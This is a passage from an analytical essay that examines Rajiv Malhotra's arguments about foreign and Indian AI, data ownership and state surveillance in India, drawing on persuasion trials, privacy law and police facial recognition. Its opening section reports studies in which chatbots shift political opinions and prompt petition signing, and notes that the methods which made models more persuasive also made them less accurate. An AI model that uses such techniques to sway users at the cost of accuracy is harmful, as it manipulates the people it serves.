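The largest trial tests Malhotra's theory that the power to influence users comes from a map of each user's psychology. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The strongest standard model moved opinions by almost 12 points on average. For one model that the researchers followed up, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. Giving models information about the user's views and background, or training them on it,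 added only 0.43 points, much less than his theory implies.

Facts and evidence worked much better. Models told to provide information were 27 percent more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The profiles in the trial were much less detailed than Facebook's, so richer ones might persuade more. But for now a company can apparently shift opinions about as well without knowing much about anyone, so laws that only restrict profiling would leave most of that power intact.

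Results comparing AI with human persuaders have changed quickly. In a trial on immigration with 5,198 people, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot did no better than a video of a teacher, either immediately or five weeks later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Its advantage came largely from speed and volume, since it wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

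People also act on what a chatbot tells them, at least when acting takes little effort. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions under their own names. In two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A campaign could therefore gain more by getting its supporters to act than by converting opponents.

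All these trials gave the AI a captive audience, which Hackenburg and colleagues expect to be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. That should be less reassuring about platforms, which already have people's attention for hours a day. A chatbot may also influence people without being instructed to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ideological framing of answers to everyday political questions differs between models. This supports Malhotra's claim that models carry values, but not that all American models carry the same ones.

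### Whom did Facebook protect in India?

Malhotra expects American platforms to impose American politics on India, but the best-known report about Facebook's conduct there alleged leniency toward India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). In August 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ankhi Das, Facebook's top policy executive in India, had opposed applying the company's hate-speech rules to T. Raja Singh, a BJP politician. Singh had said that Rohingya Muslim refugees should be shot. According to the newspaper, Das told staff that punishing BJP politicians would damage the company's business in India. Facebook said she had raised concerns about the political consequences but that these weren't the only factor, and it denied favoring any party. It banned Singh that September, and Das left the company the next month.

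The BJP has made the opposite complaint. In September 2020 one of its ministers wrote to Mark Zuckerberg accusing Facebook's staff of bias against conservatives. In NDTV's *Amit Malviya's "Hiding Behind Algorithms" Charge Against Tech Platforms*, the head of the party's IT cell demands that foreign companies make their algorithms transparent. Both sides can cite decisions they dislike, but outsiders can't check for an overall pattern of bias without the companies' data. Still, the *Journal*'s account suggests that commercial interest and fear of the government can outweigh any values the staff bring from California.

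The evidence for Malhotra's warning about riots is stronger, though it points more to neglect than to a plan. Article 14's *The Hateful Facebook Adventures Of Ragini Tiwari & Friends* reports that Facebook videos showing Tiwari, a Hindu nationalist, directing a crowd to kill Muslims went viral after the Delhi riots of February 2020. Four months later she was broadcasting live on Facebook. According to internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen released in 2021, a Facebook researcher set up a test account in 2019 as a user in Kerala and followed only the platform's recommendations. Within three weeks the feed had filled with hate speech, false stories and pictures of violence.

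A study from Germany helps to show that such posts can contribute to violence. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts increased, attacks on refugees rose more in areas with heavy Facebook use, and that this link largely disappeared during local internet outages. In India, though, a riot may start without a ranking algorithm. In 2018, mobs there killed more than 20 people after false rumors about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. Facebook owns WhatsApp, but the app delivered those messages in the order people sent them, and the people who forwarded them were mostly Indians who believed they were protecting their children.

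## Would India's own AI surveillance be safer for its democracy?

Rajiv Malhotra wants India to counter foreign influence by building and owning the technology itself. He calls for Indian platforms, Indian AI models and a national research effort on the scale of India's atomic program. Indian courts and voters could hold an Indian owner accountable more easily than they can Facebook. But if the owner is the government, or a company that needs its favor, a state with police powers would have access to the same data, a danger Malhotra writes about far less than he writes about Google.

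India has moved some way toward what he wants. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, describes plans for a national pool of 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, so that the country's AI doesn't have to run on foreign servers.

### Who should be paid for India's data?

Rajiv Malhotra calls India's data "national assets" in the excerpts on his website and complains that foolish officials give them away. In the 2021 law-journal interview, he proposed charging for the data, using drug royalties as a model. If a drug company learns that a community in the Amazon treats a disease with a certain plant, then isolates the active molecule and patents it, the community can claim a share of the income even though it never filed a patent. Malhotra argues that data is the raw material of algorithms, as the plant is of the drug, so foreign companies that train AI on Indians' data should pay too.

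The drug model has worked in India at least once. In the 1990s a research institute in Kerala developed a tonic from a plant that the Kani people had shown its scientists, and gave the Kani half of the license fee and royalties. The scientists knew whose knowledge they had used, but an AI model may learn from hundreds of millions of people, and nobody can say how much any one village contributed. Somebody, most likely the government, would have to collect the money on everyone's behalf, and the government would then earn more by gathering more data.

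The transport ministry has tried something similar. Under a 2019 policy, it sold companies bulk access to vehicle registration and driving license records. It earned about 650 million rupees, none of which went to the drivers. The ministry dropped the policy in 2020 because of privacy concerns.

Academic critics object to treating data as raw material. Mishra, in *Data as a national asset*, argues that the Indian government claims to fight the colonialism of Western technology companies but leaves that colonialism's basic assumptions in place. *India's Approach to Data Decolonisation* likewise argues that treating data as a resource perpetuates the companies' hold over people. In December 2025, a government committee proposed a narrower scheme in which AI developers would pay royalties to the creators of copyrighted works they train on. That avoids part of the problem, because a songwriter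 owns the song and would receive the money.

### AI as "a force for national stability"

On page 359 of his book, Malhotra asks serious thinkers to plan how AI could "tighten the grip on volatile situations", which is hard to reconcile with his warning. He writes that widespread law enforcement and the spread of a "grand narrative" could make AI "a force for national stability". By a grand narrative he means a shared national story and set of values. He wants Indians to draw these from their own traditions and build them into their AI. In the same passage, he warns that a few powerful elites control digital systems, which will increasingly control everyone else.

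Malhotra could answer that he means riots. He believes that foreign platforms can set one Indian community against another, and police who see a mob forming on camera can save lives. In the interview, he objected to surveillance that turns people into objects, and that objection applies to a ministry as much as to a company. He also said he was still not satisfied with India's data protection policies.

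But that dissatisfaction seems to be mostly about foreigners. In the same answer, he complains that India doesn't fully understand the threat foreign AI poses to its national security, and he doesn't mention the Indian police. Elsewhere he names evangelists, Islamists and Maoists as groups that could use AI to break up the country, so a "volatile situation" could be a riot, but also a peaceful meeting of people the government distrusts. A state that promoted one official story and used AI to police those who rejected it would be doing much of what he fears from the platforms. His plan is consistent with his warning only if an independent body can restrain the state, and he proposes none in the published excerpts.

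M. Vidyasagar, who once ran the Indian defense ministry's AI center, raised this danger at a 2021 panel on the book. He said the government should supply tools and networks but not write an AI policy. He thought it better for Indians to use open-source tools than to have a government framework that would turn the country into a surveillance state. In Banerjea's summary, Malhotra replied that the best tools weren't open, since IBM owned its Watson system and Microsoft had an exclusive license to the language model GPT-3. He mentioned facial recognition as a market in which foreign companies had a head start of hundreds of millions of faces. The summary may be incomplete, but the reply is typical of his writing, which pays more attention to who owns surveillance tools than to the people being watched.

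### Who watches the Kumbh Mela?

Foreign researchers and later the Indian state have both collected data at the Kumbh Mela pilgrimage, so the two can be compared there. A Harvard team studied the 2013 festival in Prayagraj, then called Allahabad. In *Why the Kumbh Mela Is at Risk*, which Organiser published in December 2015, Malhotra objected that the team called its work "mapping", because British officials had mapped India's people and customs in order to control them. He expected the researchers to move on to interference, with studies of caste, women's rights and pollution. He advised Hindu leaders to let only practicing insiders gather and analyze data.

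Harvard describes the project in more ordinary terms. According to the Mittal South Asia Institute's *Mapping India's Kumbh Mela*, its cornerstone was a dashboard that gave health officials real-time data on disease. Officials need to know if diarrhea suddenly spreads through one group of tents, regardless of who does the mapping.

Malhotra later complained that Yogi Adityanath's government had given the festival's data work to foreigners. The journal that interviewed him dates this to 2017, which is probably wrong because Prayagraj held no Kumbh Mela until 2019. Adityanath became chief minister of Uttar Pradesh in March 2017, according to the Bridge Initiative's *Yogi Adityanath Factsheet* (2024).

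Malhotra didn't name the project, but EY's *How ancient traditions extend their reach via digital transformation* describes one he may have meant. EY, a multinational consulting firm, made a digital map of the 2019 festival site, tracked opinion about the festival on social media and helped coordinate a control center with 1,100 cameras. Malhotra asked why the state hadn't turned to Indian universities, but it did give at least one, the Bangalore business school IIMB, a grant to study the same festival.

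By 2025 Adityanath's government had a much larger system. Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025) reports that it included about 2,760 cameras, as well as drones and software that warned of crowd surges, fires and people crossing barricades. Only about 250 of the cameras used AI, according to Deccan Herald's *AI-based surveillance to boost safety of pilgrims at Kumbh Mela, say officials*. ID Tech Wire's *AI and Facial Recognition to Manage 400M Pilgrims* reports that organizers also planned to use facial recognition to find missing people.

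The authorities had good reason to watch the crowd. More than 400 people died at the festival on a single day in 1954, according to Gulf News' *India uses AI to stop stampedes at Kumbh Mela*, and a crush killed 36 in 2013.

On January 29, 2025, another crush killed at least 30 people. An official told Context that the cameras had sent timely alerts but there weren't enough police on the ground to act on them. The state later put the death toll at 37, while a BBC investigation counted at least 82. The India Forum's *The 'Spectacle' of the 'Mahakumbh'* (2025) contrasts the careful AI count of pilgrims with the poor count of the dead. Indian ownership gave the state more information but didn't make officials more open about their failures.

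If India runs the surveillance itself, a pilgrim can vote against Adityanath, ask his officials for records or sue them in an Indian court, and no foreign government can easily use the footage as leverage. But an Indian official can reuse a picture as easily as a foreign official can, and is more likely to have a reason to arrest the person in it.

The next festival may test Malhotra's ideas more directly. In *AI Agents for Kumbh Mela*, Dhavse, Gedam and colleagues (2026) propose giving every registered pilgrim at Nashik in 2027 a personal AI agent that speaks more than 20 Indian languages. It would help with transport and payments and offer spiritual guidance. They plan a trial with 10,000 people and promise to share data only with consent. The group includes Maharashtra state officials, an MIT researcher and staff of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, so it doesn't fit neatly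 into either of Malhotra's camps. If people trust the agent with their money and their religious life, it could go through all five of his stages, even on an Indian server.

### Which laws restrain the Indian state?

In August 2017 nine judges of India's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right. In *India's Data Is a National Asset*, Suri calls this the moment when data governance became a matter of rights. Under the ruling, the state may intrude on privacy only if a law allows it, the aim is legitimate and the intrusion is proportionate to the aim. The next year the court relied on the ruling to stop private companies from demanding Aadhaar, the national identity number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. It let the government keep requiring the number for welfare and taxes.

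The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 restricts companies much more than the police. Suppose a student passes a shop's camera on her way to a protest and a police camera when she arrives. The shop will generally need her consent, or another legal ground, to use a scan of her face, and she can ask it to delete the record. The police don't need her consent if they use the image to prevent or investigate a crime, and she can't use the act to make them show or delete it. The central government can also exempt a whole agency for reasons such as security or public order, and it appoints the board that enforces the act.

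The privacy rules that the Indian government issued in November 2025 give companies until May 2027 to meet most of their duties. The rules also let officials demand data from a company and, in security cases, forbid the company to tell the user. Companies must keep certain records and logs for at least a year, so a law meant to protect privacy also ensures that they hold data officials can demand.

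The minister responsible, Ashwini Vaishnaw, defended the exemptions by asking whether a government should stop to seek consent after an earthquake. He also said that Europe's data law had 16 exemptions and India's only four. An emergency like an earthquake does justify an exemption, but a much narrower one. European law requires limits on privacy to be necessary and proportionate, and independent regulators enforce the law. B. N. Srikrishna, the retired judge who led the drafting of India's first data protection bill, warned in 2019 that the government's revised version could create an "Orwellian state", and the 2023 act kept the power that worried him.

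### Facial recognition at protests

Delhi's police first acquired facial recognition to look for missing children, and told a court in 2018 that it was accurate about 2 percent of the time. They later used it to identify suspected rioters. In March 2020 Home Minister Amit Shah told Parliament that software had identified more than 1,900 people from footage of the Delhi riots, with the help of photos supplied for voter cards and driving licenses.

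In 2022 the police told the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, that they treated a similarity of 80 percent as a match. That doesn't mean a match is 80 percent likely to be right. If the software compares one blurred face with millions of license photos, many strangers may reach that score.

The issue reached the Supreme Court in 2026. That July, students gathered at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's best-known protest site, over leaked questions from the national medical entrance exam. *When State Watches Protest* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a command vehicle that drove in behind them with cameras on a telescopic mast. *Explained* (Kava and Karunakaran) reports that this Indian surveillance also used smart glasses made by Meta, Facebook's parent company and the kind of company Malhotra warns about.

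Bakshi's *MP Moves Supreme Court Against Police Use Of Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) reports that A. A. Rahim, a member of Parliament, petitioned the court that month. In August the judges asked the government and the police to respond. According to Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026), the petition also asks the court to make private vendors delete the biometric data they collected. India has no law specifically on facial recognition, so the case could show whether the 2017 ruling restrains the police without such a law.

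Critics see the cameras as a political weapon. Devadiya and Anand (2026) write in *India's Surveillance Gap* of "criminal profiling" of the protesters, and Inzamam and Kar (2026) say in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* that the government is using AI to stamp out dissent. The police have continued to expand the system. McConvey (2026) reports in *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* that in October they were planning AI-equipped riot vans and a network of facial recognition cameras.

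The government argues that such systems make cities safer with fewer police. *Sentinels in the System*, from the government think tank NITI Aayog, credits AI cameras with cutting response times by up to 40 percent and detecting anomalies, such as abandoned objects, with more than 85 percent accuracy. But at 85 percent accuracy, most alarms can be false when such objects are rare. If 10 of 10,000 scenes contain an abandoned bag and the software is right 85 percent of the time for every kind of scene, it will find eight or nine of the bags and raise about 1,500 false alarms. Errors are more serious when the software matches faces, because a false match to a rioter can put someone in jail, while a false alarm about a bag wastes only a few minutes of an officer's time.

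### Can the government trace a WhatsApp message?

Malhotra welcomed the social media rules of February 2021 for their local complaint officers, but his article on them doesn't discuss their clause on tracing messages. The clause requires large messaging services to be able to identify the first person in India who sent a given message, if a court or an authorized official orders it in a serious case. The government wants to find the people who start rumors like the ones that led to the mob killings of 2018. It points out that an order can't require the company to reveal what a message says, and that officials must try less intrusive methods first.

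WhatsApp challenged the clause in the Delhi High Court in May 2021. Its encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Because the company can't know in advance which message the police will ask about, it argued that it would have to keep a trace of every message. In 2024 its lawyer told the judges that WhatsApp would leave India if it had to break its encryption. Tracing might also fail to identify who started a rumor, since the first person to send it on WhatsApp may have copied it from a website. WhatsApp has a business to protect, but it is also an American company defending Indians' privacy against their own government, which Malhotra's account hardly allows for.

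Later changes gave users more of the local remedy he wanted, but also gave the government more power. Since 2023, Indians have been able to appeal platforms' decisions to government-appointed committees. In February 2026, the government reduced the deadline for platforms to comply with official takedown orders from 36 hours to three, which leaves them little time to question an order. The courts have set some limits. In 2024, the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that would have let a government unit label news about the government as false.

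### Does India have anything like social credit?

India has no national plan like China's for rewarding trustworthy people and punishing others, but some of its officials use similar methods. Telangana's state government linked its databases to find people who were too well off for subsidized food, though it didn't score their behavior. The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists, reported in 2024 that the state had canceled more than 1.8 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. One widow lost her subsidized food because of a record she couldn't see, in which the software had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name.

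In 2021, police in Kashmir adopted a practice closer to China's blacklists. They told officers to check whether applicants for passports and government jobs had taken part in stone-throwing or other unrest, and to consult camera and drone footage. Unlike a debtor on the Chinese courts' list, an applicant might have no conviction or judgment against them and no debt to pay off to clear their name.

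Public opposition can still defeat some surveillance plans in India. In late November 2025 the telecom department ordered phone makers to install a government security app on every new phone and make sure users couldn't disable it. Opposition politicians and privacy groups protested, and the government withdrew the order within days of it becoming public. The app would have affected almost everyone who bought a phone. Cameras at a protest affect far fewer people, many of whom the government already regards as opponents. Delhi's police are planning to buy more of these cameras.
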